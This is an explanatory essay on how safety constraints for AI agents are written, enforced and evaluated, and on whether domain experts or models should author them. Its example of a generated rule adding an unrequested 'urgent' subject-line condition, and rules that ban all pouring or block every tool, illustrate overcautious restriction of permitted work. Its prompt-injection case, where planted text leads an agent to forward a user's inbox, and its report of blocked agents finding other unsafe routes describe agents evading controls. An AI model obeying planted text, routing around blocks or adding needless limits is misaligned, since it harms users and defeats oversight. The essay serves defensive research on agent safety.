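# Safety constraints for AI agents: written by domain experts or generated automatically

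## What a constraint specification is and what makes it reliable

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions in software or in the physical world, such as searching a mailbox, cancelling a flight, executing code or steering a robot arm. Most agents today run on a large language model. The model sometimes chooses badly, by mistake or because somebody has tricked it, so developers hold agents to explicit constraints, which state what an agent must not do or may do only under a condition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "refunds above $50 require approval". The whole set of constraints on an agent is its specification. It can be written by domain experts, who have working knowledge of the field in which the agent acts, or generated by a model or learning algorithm from a policy document, a user's request or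 records of past behaviour. Which source gives more reliable safety depends on what a specification has to get right.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are named functions with arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts which calls an agent may make, and gives this example. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent finds the email, learns that it should summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, looks up the account name and reads twenty messages. One message contains a prompt injection, which is planted text meant to redirect an agent that reads it. This one tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent does so, then posts the summary as asked, and the user may not notice anything wrong.

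A trajectory is the full sequence of calls and results. Constraints often apply to the trajectory and cannot be checked by looking at a single call. *Soteria* (2026) gives a formula requiring every cancellation of a reservation to come after a lookup of that same reservation. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading credentials is harmless and calling an outside service is routine, but doing one after the other may be theft.

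The enforcer is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed call against the rules and allows or blocks it. In the email example, the rules in force don't permit `send_email`, so the enforcer blocks the call regardless of what the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses an older term from computer security, the reference monitor, and keeps the traditional requirement that every request must pass through the check.

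Such a program has no judgement, so it needs exact rules, which are scarce. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents and found that 61% include no requirement for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% include only goals, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe", a word they don't define.

### One rule, part by part

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for formal rules, meaning constraints that a program can evaluate without interpretation. Their introductory case is an agent with access to a user's money. The user asks it to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son and regularly receives money. There may also be a new colleague called Bob. The rule for this case is short:

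```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule. The trigger is the event at which the enforcer consults the rule, here the moment before a `Transfer` call runs. In other rules, the trigger is a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The check holds one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no tests. The exclamation mark means "not", so this test is true when the recipient is outside the family. A rule with several predicates fires only when all of them are true, so each additional predicate makes the rule narrower.

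The last part, the enforcement, specifies what happens when the rule fires. `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user, who either lets the transfer run or ends the task. A rule can also stop the agent outright, run a fixed substitute action, or have the language model examine its own plan, though this last option leaves the decision to the model the rule is meant to restrain.

Most of the difficulty is in writing `is_to_family_member`. The language provides the structure of a rule, but somebody must still write the function that returns true or false for a given recipient. Wang and colleagues let users supply these functions or have a language model write them in Python. One of their rules for a household robot forbids pouring liquid onto anything that is not a "wettable object", and its predicate is a list of permitted targets such as houseplants. If a plant is missing from the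 list, the robot can't water it. If the family predicate compares first names and ignores account numbers, the agent sends the money to the colleague called Bob without asking, which is the case that motivated the rule.

### Three jobs under one name

Writing constraints involves three jobs that require different knowledge. One is deciding what is unacceptable. Skill in logic is not enough for this, because it is a judgement about risk that varies with the setting. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself may be unsafe in a hospital but permissible in a research laboratory.

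Somebody then has to express the decision exactly, and this can fail even in plain English. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline policy that offers $50 to customers with delayed flights who request a modification. The airline meant to compensate every affected customer, but an agent that follows the wording denies the money to anyone who reports a delay and doesn't want to change their booking. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between requirements, which are abstract goals that a model may interpret and nobody can verify, and specifications, which a program can enforce.

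The remaining task is to keep the rules current. Ma and colleagues observe that the rules stay fixed while developers update the model, connect new tools and revise the prompts. Rules that worked at launch begin to block harmless work or fail to cover new hazards. In the transfer example, the rule would be outdated as soon as the son changed banks.

One person rarely has all of this knowledge. The user knows who Bob is, a bank's fraud staff know which transfers go wrong, and an engineer knows what arguments `Transfer` takes. Domain experts are much better suited to deciding what a constraint should require than to expressing it, so even for the same agent, experts may be the better choice for one job and automatic generation for the other.

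### Four kinds of automatic generation

Automatic generation also covers several practices, and they differ mainly in how much of the deciding people have done before the model starts.

When constraints are translated from a policy document, the people who wrote the policy still decide what the agent may do. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract candidate rules from the written policy of an airline or a shop, then an ordinary program to repair or reject candidates with structural faults. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a formal language in which developers write constraints on the order of actions, and reports that models can also produce these constraints from written policies.

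A model that drafts rules from a description of a hazard has less information to work from. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the household robot, they added guidelines such as keeping stove burners clear of objects that cannot be heated, and the model had to work out which objects those were. Hong and colleagues automated more of the work in writing a policy for an assistant that handles medical records. They prompted GPT-5.2 with the use case and the list of tools and got 50 requirements. An automated hazard analysis then produced 5,138 further candidates, which they sampled and condensed to 38. They acknowledge that this analysis involved no expert judgement.

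Rules can also be written for a single user request and last only for that task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) argues that people who write fixed rules cannot foresee every context, so their rules are too strict in some contexts and too permissive in others. In the paper's system, a model writes the rules based on the request and information that the developer trusts. When asked to answer urgent work email, the model prohibited `delete_email` and allowed `send_email` only from the user, only to addresses at the user's workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The user had not mentioned subject lines, and the condition the model added would block a reply to an urgent message if the subject line lacked that word.

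In learning from labelled cases, people mark past trajectories as safe or unsafe and an algorithm fits rules to these labels. Ma and colleagues start from an existing rule set. If a rule blocks every destructive file operation but people have labelled the deletion of temporary files as safe, the algorithm adds an exception for temporary files. If the rule misses dangerous deletions made through a different function, the algorithm adds a branch for that function. The labellers judge individual cases and don't have to state a principle. However, the algorithm has 16 to 24 predicates per domain, and it cannot learn a distinction for which it has no predicate.

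### Measuring reliability

A comparison between such different sources needs a measure that ignores where a specification came from. Let U be the set of unacceptable trajectories and F the set that the specification forbids. The misses are U ∖ F, the trajectories that are unacceptable and nonetheless permitted. The wrongful blocks are F ∖ U, acceptable and nonetheless forbidden. Choi and colleagues define a "policy gap" in much the same spirit, as all the combinations of situation and action on which the written policy and the required policy disagree. Their definition lumps the two errors together. In practice one of them usually costs more, and the expected loss takes account of that:

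```
L = c_m · P(U ∖ F) + c_b · P(F ∖ U)
```

P is the probability that a run of the agent falls into the set, c_m is the loss from a miss, and c_b is the loss from a wrongful block. For a given agent and use, the specification with the lower L is more reliable. Using a single c_m for all misses is a simplification, since a leaked patient database and an unapproved $60 refund both count as misses, but the leak does far more harm.

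A result from Ma and colleagues shows how much hangs on the costs. On trajectories of an agent that runs code, a hand-written rule set wrongly blocked 31 and missed 1. A language model that classified trajectories with the help of a few labelled examples wrongly blocked none and missed 12. The classifier is no written specification, but it too forbids a certain set of trajectories, so the formula applies. With the cost of a wrongful block set at 1, the totals are:

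| | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Loss if a miss costs 2 | Loss if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 31 | 1 | 33 | 41 |
| Classifier | 0 | 12 | 24 | 120 |

The ranking reverses when a miss is 31/11, or about 2.8, times as harmful as a wrongful block. The classifier may well be the better guard for an agent that works on throwaway files, but it almost certainly is not for an agent on a server with customer data.

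Most papers report precision and recall, which come from the same four counts: unsafe and blocked, unsafe and permitted, safe and blocked, safe and permitted. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe cases that were blocked. The hand-written rules blocked 68 trajectories, including 37 of the 38 unsafe ones, for a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.97. The classifier had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.68. Neither measure accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. Papers also use the terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues report 95.56% for their household robot both as precision and as the share of risky cases stopped, which is normally called recall.

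Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common unsafe cases are. A specification that forbids 95% of unacceptable trajectories and 5% of acceptable ones has a precision of 0.95 on a test set with 100 of each. In a workload of 10,000 trajectories with 100 unacceptable ones, it correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks 495, so its precision drops to 0.16. The code-running data of Ma and colleagues contain 91 unsafe and 100 safe trajectories, a higher share of unsafe cases than most deployed agents will encounter.

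P is not fixed either, because a blocked agent tries something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites an experiment in which an enforcer blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Hong and colleagues found that task completion held steady or improved under their rules, and suggest that a clear refusal prompts the agent to retry safely.

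### Perfect enforcement of a wrong rule

An enforcer that never fails reduces the probability of F to zero, but it does not prevent the misses, and it carries out every wrongful block. Yu and colleagues found that a model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked all tools until the user was authenticated. This rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another extracted rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read information, such as a flight's status. People notice faults like these on the first day of use, but they don't notice that a rule permits too much until harm occurs.

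Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system satisfies its specification, or in the notation of Dantas and colleagues, whether a plan π satisfies a property φ. Validation checks whether φ expresses what its writers intended. A proof that an agent can never violate φ does not show that φ matches that intent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for strict enforcement but acknowledges that enforcement does not establish that a policy captures the intended constraints, and it lists checking this as an open research problem. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise acknowledge that their policies are only as good as the generator's understanding of the user's preferences and of social norms.

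A well-formed specification can still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues describe language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, as usually well formed, but they report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% were correct in meaning. A program can check form, but checking meaning requires someone who knows what was intended. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) accordingly treats writing a policy and having its author validate the compiled version as separate problems.

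### Who the "experts" are

In most of this literature, "manual" rules are ones a computer scientist wrote for the paper. Ma and colleagues call their baseline "expert-designed", but it is the AgentSpec rule set, which Wang and colleagues wrote themselves from descriptions of the risks in their test data. Tsai and Bagdasarian compared their generated rules with two fixed policies they wrote themselves, both of which an IT department would be unlikely to adopt. One forbade every action that changes anything, and the other allowed everything except deletion.

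The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Researchers write rules knowing which hazards the test covers (Wang and colleagues produced 25 rules for a data set with 25 categories of risk), while practitioners can't know in the same way which hazards are still to come. But a nurse or a claims handler has seen years of complaints and near misses that appear in no data set. When generated rules beat "expert" rules in such an experiment, the result suggests that models write better rules than researchers do, but whether they write better rules than practitioners remains a guess.

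## Arguments about who can know what to forbid

Experiments have mostly compared constraints written by models with constraints written by researchers, so the case for having practitioners write them rests largely on arguments about what each kind of author can know. Some of these arguments count against every author, human or machine, and one is more about who has the right to decide than about knowledge.

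### No author can list every case

Contract lawyers and economists knew this problem long before AI agents existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an agent with hiring a worker. Ideally, a complete contingent contract would set the worker's reward in advance for every action in every situation. People can't write one because they fail to think of some situations, leave out others to save drafting time, and have to omit conditions that a court could not verify. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. A farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably does not mean to promise delivery after a hurricane, though the contract makes no exception for one.

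Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about reward functions, the numerical scores that an agent learns to maximise, but their reasoning also applies to constraints. A specification is finite and written before the agent acts, and the agent will meet situations that the author did not imagine. The specification will therefore permit some unacceptable actions or forbid some acceptable ones, whether an expert wrote it or a program generated it.

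People get by with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on boxes, it knocks the vase over. A worker paid by the box walks around it, because she knows that her employer, a court or her own conscience would hold her responsible. An enforcer has only its rules, so if none covers the vase, it lets the robot knock it over. A general rule against disturbing things would not help much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes may contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case delivering them matters more than protecting the vase.

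Tsai and Bagdasarian propose writing constraints for each request separately. This leaves fewer cases to foresee, but the model still writes the constraints before the agent acts. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from their manager. The model is not given the text of the email, because an attacker could have planted instructions there, so it cannot predict which actions the tasks will need.

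If authors can't foresee everything, they might do better to settle less in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, works out when that is true for law. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act, whereas a court decides the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be long and full of exceptions. Some complaints that rules are too blunt are therefore complaints about short rules.

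Whether the law uses a rule or a standard, someone has to work out what the right conduct is. The lawmaker does this once for a rule, whereas a standard leaves it to everyone who acts and to the court. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. If a constraint costs D to research and write and saves s on each decision, it pays for itself after D/s cases. For example, a refund limit that took $5,000 of staff time and saves 50 cents of review per refund pays for itself after 10,000 refunds, which a large shop may process in a few weeks. An expert's time would almost never be worth spending on a request that a user makes only once. A model that drafts constraints for a few cents lowers D, which makes rules worthwhile in many more situations, provided the rules are good enough.

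Judging actions afterwards also works badly for some harms, because a later judgement can't undo the leak of a patient database to a stranger. For agents, the nearest useful equivalent of a standard is a person or model that judges each tool call just before it runs, which adds work to every call.

### Experts know more than they can state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. We can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't explain how. If expertise is partly tacit in this way, rules taken from experts leave out part of what they know, because a formal rule contains only what somebody managed to state. A claims handler may spot a fraudulent claim at a glance but, when asked how, give a reason that fits only half of the fraudulent claims she has caught.

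The people who built expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules taken from specialists, faced this problem in practice. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called their work knowledge engineering and named acquiring experts' knowledge as one of its important technical problems. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the same work, defines knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation" of expertise from a source to a program. The transformation is worrying because experts may not recognise their skill once it has been turned into rules, or notice what the rules lack.

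Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report that systems such as Mycin, a program for medical diagnosis and prescription, mostly contained ready-made tactics for a single task, and that their knowledge was often encoded without its limits. In a safety constraint, this omission can be dangerous. If a pharmacist states a maximum dose with adults in mind and nobody records the word "adults", the enforcer will apply the same maximum to a child.

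None of this shows that a model should write the rules instead. A model trained on text learns from what people wrote down, so its training also largely lacks the knowledge that no expert could put into words. But text includes many case reports and complaints, and a model may pick up patterns in them that no single expert has stated. For common hazards, that could be an advantage over interviewing one specialist.

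A model cannot know local facts from its training, such as which of two people called Bob is the user's son, or that a particular ward keeps two drugs with similar names on the same shelf. Unlike tacit knowledge, these facts are easy to state. The ward nurse could explain where the drugs are kept if asked, but she has never had a reason to publish it. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user for more context of this kind.

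Tacit knowledge and local knowledge therefore have to be collected differently. An expert who can't state a principle can often still label cases. To get a local fact from an expert, somebody only needs to ask the right question, and a model may be quite good at producing such questions.

### A generated constraint can repeat the agent's mistake

Constraints matter when the agent is wrong. If one language model drives the agent and another writes its constraints from the same request or policy document, both may misread the same sentence. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Bob, meaning their son, and the agent picks a colleague with the same name. A generator that makes the same mistake will write a rule that permits transfers to the colleague, and the enforcer will approve the payment.

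Let E be the event that the agent attempts an unacceptable action, and M the event that the constraint permits it. The rate of harm is

```
P(harm) = P(E) · P(M | E)
```

The last term is the share of the agent's own errors that the constraint misses. If an agent errs in 2% of tasks, a constraint that misses 10% of those errors leaves harm in 0.2% of tasks. A constraint that misses 50% of them, because it is based on the same misreading as the agent's error, leaves harm in 1% of tasks, five times as many.

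| Constraint | Share of the agent's errors missed | Harmful tasks in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 |
| Accurate, with separate errors | 10% | 20 |
| Mediocre, with separate errors | 30% | 60 |
| Accurate in general, but shares the agent's misreadings | 50% | 100 |

If a constraint generator repeats 44% of the agent's errors and misses a tenth of the remaining 56%, it misses about half of them in total, so the overlap need not be extreme to matter. A mediocre author with different blind spots would then be the better choice, even if the generator scored higher on a general test. A constraint is best judged by how many of the particular agent's errors it stops.

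The argument assumes that human authors make errors independently, but a well-known experiment gives reason not to assume this of authors who work separately. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the practice of having several teams write the same program and letting the majority decide each output. Engineers had assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

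Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent, a figure implied by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault they had found involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain these faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

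Clearer policies prevent shared errors only where unclear wording causes them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes of Knight and Leveson's result. Knight and Leveson rejected that explanation. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and in their opinion none of the common faults came from its wording. They thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. If they are right, a clearer policy document removes some shared misreadings, but human and machine authors will still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

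Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required.

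Using a different company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, which Ron and colleagues count as strong evidence for the method. However, a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the original 387, and voting works very well against one unusually bad program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, on errors that at least two of their members shared.

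Studies of other tasks also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. Better models would therefore make fewer mistakes, but not necessarily more varied ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper cites other work that gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models which get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

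These results make shared errors between an agent and a generator quite likely, but they don't establish the 50% used in the calculation. The legal test and the forecasts involve no constraints, and models agree on a multiple-choice test partly because there are few wrong options to choose from. Knight and Leveson measured how often humans fail together, and the later papers measured how often models do. None of these experiments measured how often a human author fails on the same cases as a model-driven agent, which the choice between an expert and a generator depends on.

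The person who made the policy does have one advantage. An airline manager who decided that every delayed passenger should get $50 may express this badly, but she can't misread her own intention. An engineer who encodes her document can misread it where it is ambiguous, just as a model can. Shielding the generator from untrusted text protects it from planted instructions, another shared cause of error, but doesn't prevent honest misreadings.

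### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

The choice between the two guards for a code-running agent depended on how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful block, which knowledge of code does not settle. Similarly, a pharmacologist can estimate how many doses a constraint would delay and how many overdoses it would prevent, but pharmacology does not settle how many delays a hospital should accept to prevent one overdose. That is a choice about people's interests, and it belongs to those who are accountable for the outcome. On this argument, even a wise constraint lacks the necessary accountability if a model generated it, because a model is not accountable for anything.

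The same reasoning limits domain experts, since a consultant may know more about overdoses than anyone at the hospital and still have no right to set its policy. The hospital's right is also limited, because patients bear the risk and the law restricts what a hospital may impose on them. For software agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assigns the policy to an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer. Those three can easily disagree, and if the specification doesn't settle whose constraint prevails, whoever wrote the enforcer decides.

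Authority also matters when the specification doesn't cover a case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from the economics of contracts: when the parties can't write a complete contract, someone must have the right to decide what it leaves out, and the parties do best jointly if that right goes to the one whose unwritten decisions matter most. For an agent in a hospital, someone must likewise be chosen for the enforcer to ask when no rule applies, and that may well be a different person for a prescription than for a meeting-room booking.

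Most people who favour automatic generation would reply that the model only drafts the constraints and the hospital approves them. Approval can be enough to give the constraints authority. Parliaments, for example, give authority to laws that civil servants drafted. But members of a parliament can call witnesses and amend the text, and the hospital's committee may not have similar powers.

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to put one's preferred choice into effect, from real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this distinction to AI. A committee that signs a draft exercises formal authority. Suppose a model's draft lets the agent change a dose by up to 10% without a doctor. A committee that sees only this line and signs it has approved a number that the model picked. If it also sees how many overdoses and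 how many delays to expect at 5%, 10% and 20%, it can make the choice itself. If the draft contains no rule for patients with kidney disease, the committee has nothing to reject, so somebody has to look for missing constraints separately.

Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers ask the user to approve each policy, and their generator attaches a plain-language reason to every constraint. Users who can't read regular expressions, the patterns in which the constraints are written, can therefore approve a policy, but they are approving the reasons rather than the constraints. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, "perhaps automated", to check that the two match. If the expert is another language model, the user's consent depends on a check that may make the same errors as the generator.

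Approval thus answers the argument from authority if the approver sees the consequences of the alternatives, can change the draft, and has some way to find what it leaves out. Finding out how often reviewers notice mistakes under realistic conditions requires experiments.

### Proofs of safety need a definition of harm

Proposals for guaranteed safety demand the most from whoever writes the specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the premise that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They infer that systems whose failure would be grave need a quantitative guarantee. Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes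 which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system satisfies the specification in that world model or bounds the probability that it fails to.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain a safety specification by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | How people obtain the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | They use none |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference |
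| 2 | An opaque AI system interprets a text in ordinary language |
| 3 | People write formal rules by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic sets the structure, and neural networks decide when a human concept applies |
| 5 | An AI system composes the specification from parts, and people audit all the parts |
| 6 | People write formal rules by hand for comprehensive properties, with great effort |
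| 7 | The specification encodes everything that people might want in every context |

Hand-written rules for agents, such as "ask before sending money outside the family", belong at level 3. The ranking places comprehensive human authorship higher than machine authorship with a human audit, and both higher than the hand-written rules that developers can manage today. But it assumes that each approach succeeds, and the chance of success surely falls towards the bottom of the table. Level 7 is equivalent to a complete contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider it impossible to build a community's norms and values into an AI system in this way.

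An obvious objection to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues is that it leaves the hardest part to somebody else. They raise much of this objection themselves when they ask how one would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification's author can substitute something measurable for harm, but a system that optimises strongly may find harmful actions that still satisfy the substitute. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A specification for a capable agent therefore has to be more accurate than one for a weak agent.

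Errors in a specification are also harder to detect than errors in a world model. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues discount the guarantee over n steps to (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, this is about 90%. Engineers can estimate ε by comparing predictions with what happens. They can't test a definition of harm this way because it isn't a prediction, so someone can find an error in it only by judging that an outcome was bad. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, which helps if at least one of them is close to right.

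Proponents of methods that promise proof also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to their approach. This is true, but a wrong statement does more damage to a method that promises proof than to one that promises only improvement. They also propose conservative specifications, which forbid more than necessary to be sure of forbidding enough. These specifications reduce misses but increase wrongful blocks, and somebody with authority has to accept that trade-off.

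Their most convincing reply is that many useful specifications don't require a definition of harm. A machine can be provably impossible to log into without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser can be provably unable to make certain pathogens. In such cases, domain experts can write a list of what to forbid that is short enough for others to check. For self-driving cars, they propose a book of ranked rules, with a smaller core that a backup system keeps to when the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. They expect domain experts to encode some parts of the accompanying world model and engineers to learn others from data.

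For open-ended agents, Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will suggest specifications, criticise them, and produce cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. Producing such cases is promising because experts are best at judging concrete cases. But if the models that write the specifications share a misreading, the candidates will agree on the cases experts most need to see, and this method will not show them those cases.

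## Experiments with rules for agents that have one fixed job

An airline's booking agent has a dozen or so tools and a policy of a few pages, so its developers can hope to write down most of the constraints that matter. Nobody can do that for an assistant that browses the web and runs arbitrary commands. The experiments that come closest to comparing hand-written rules with generated ones therefore use agents with a single job, such as serving an airline's customers or updating medical records.

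The 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed show the same divide. Of these, 85% have no requirements or only vague goals, and only seven have requirements precise enough to verify. In two of those seven, the requirements apply to single tasks. The other five all test agents with a fixed range of work, four of them in customer service.

The missing requirements can't easily be recovered from the test cases. Hong and colleagues considered deriving policies for 20 benchmarks that lacked them but gave up because the expected answers conflicted. For example, no sensible rule, whether written by a person or an algorithm, fits two cases in a benchmark for sales software. The agent is expected to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a potential customer is "qualified" when the user asks it to consider recent discussions, but to answer when the user asks it to judge this after "assessing"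 recent discussions.

### How much of a policy a formal rule can enforce

Hong and colleagues then divided three policies into individual requirements to see which ones a program could enforce. The first is the airline policy from τ²-bench, a widely used test in which a model plays customers who contact an agent. The second comes from CAR-bench and governs a voice assistant in a car. The third is the 88-requirement policy for medical records that they had generated with models for MedAgentBench, a test that had no safety policy of its own. They excluded sentences that only give information or that no agent action could satisfy.

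| Policy | Written by | Requirements left | Enforceable by a formal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Benchmark developers | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | Benchmark developers | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | Models | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The share is lowest for the medical policy, which models drafted, but the reason may be that medicine is harder to formalise. Thirty-one medical requirements dropped out, some because the model had invented something that the agent's tools could not do.

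Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. The requirements that are hard to write as formal rules concern tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but a program can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that keeps the compensation tools locked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". They describe the choice between the two rules as an engineering decision, but the airline ought to make it, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing under the cruder rule.

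### Hand-written rules against rules by o1

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues tested rules from both sources on three agents. For each agent, they wrote or collected one set of rules and had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, generate another.

| Agent | Result with hand-written rules | Result with o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run | Caught 87.26% of risky cases |
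| Household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Caught 95.56% of risky cases |
| Drives a car | Kept to the law in 8 of 8 scenarios | Kept to the law in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The hand-written rules look better in every row, but only the driving row is a fair comparison. For code, Wang and colleagues gave the agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run 422 programs, of which the hand-written rules flagged 79%. In two categories, the 58 programs that the agent wrote did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those raises the share to 91%, which agrees with the paper's claim of "over 90%". Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them (about one in six) harmless, including all 24 in the category for unsafe loading of stored data.

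The figure for o1 is consistent with 589 of the 675 cases left after 75 served as examples, so it has a different denominator. All of those cases were risky, so the test could not detect wrongful blocks, and a rule that forbade all code would have caught 100%. Some of o1's misses came from following its examples too literally. When the examples named certain configuration files in `/etc/`, a directory of system settings, o1 protected those files but not similar ones, whereas an administrator would probably have protected the whole directory.

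The paper's double use of 95.56% for the household robot, as precision and as the share of risky cases stopped, can't be squared with the 70.96% that it gives as recall. The test had 225 risky cases, since o1 had seen 25 of the 250 as examples, and 215 of 225 is 95.56%. No whole number of cases out of 225 comes to 70.96%. But if the rules blocked 303 cases in total, 215 correct blocks would be 70.96% of them. Wang and colleagues have therefore probably swapped the two names:

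| Reading of the two figures | Risky cases missed | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Names swapped: recall 95.56%, precision 70.96% | 10 | 88 |
| Names as published: precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% | About 65 | About 7 |

The two readings give very different pictures of o1's rules. On the likelier one, the rules let little through and blocked a lot of harmless work. One of the faults that Wang and colleagues describe would have this effect. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The guideline was vague, and the researchers had written it themselves when they summarised the data set into ten guidelines for o1. Its other mistakes could let unsafe actions through. A rule about putting down lighted candles did not check whether the robot was holding one, and a rule about stoves did not classify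 a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

The hand-written rules for the robot interfered less with safe tasks, lowering its success rate on them from 58.62% to 54.26%. With these rules, the agent completed none of the hazardous tasks. Without them, it completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 69% of those that damaged property. Wang and colleagues did not run the same trial with o1's rules.

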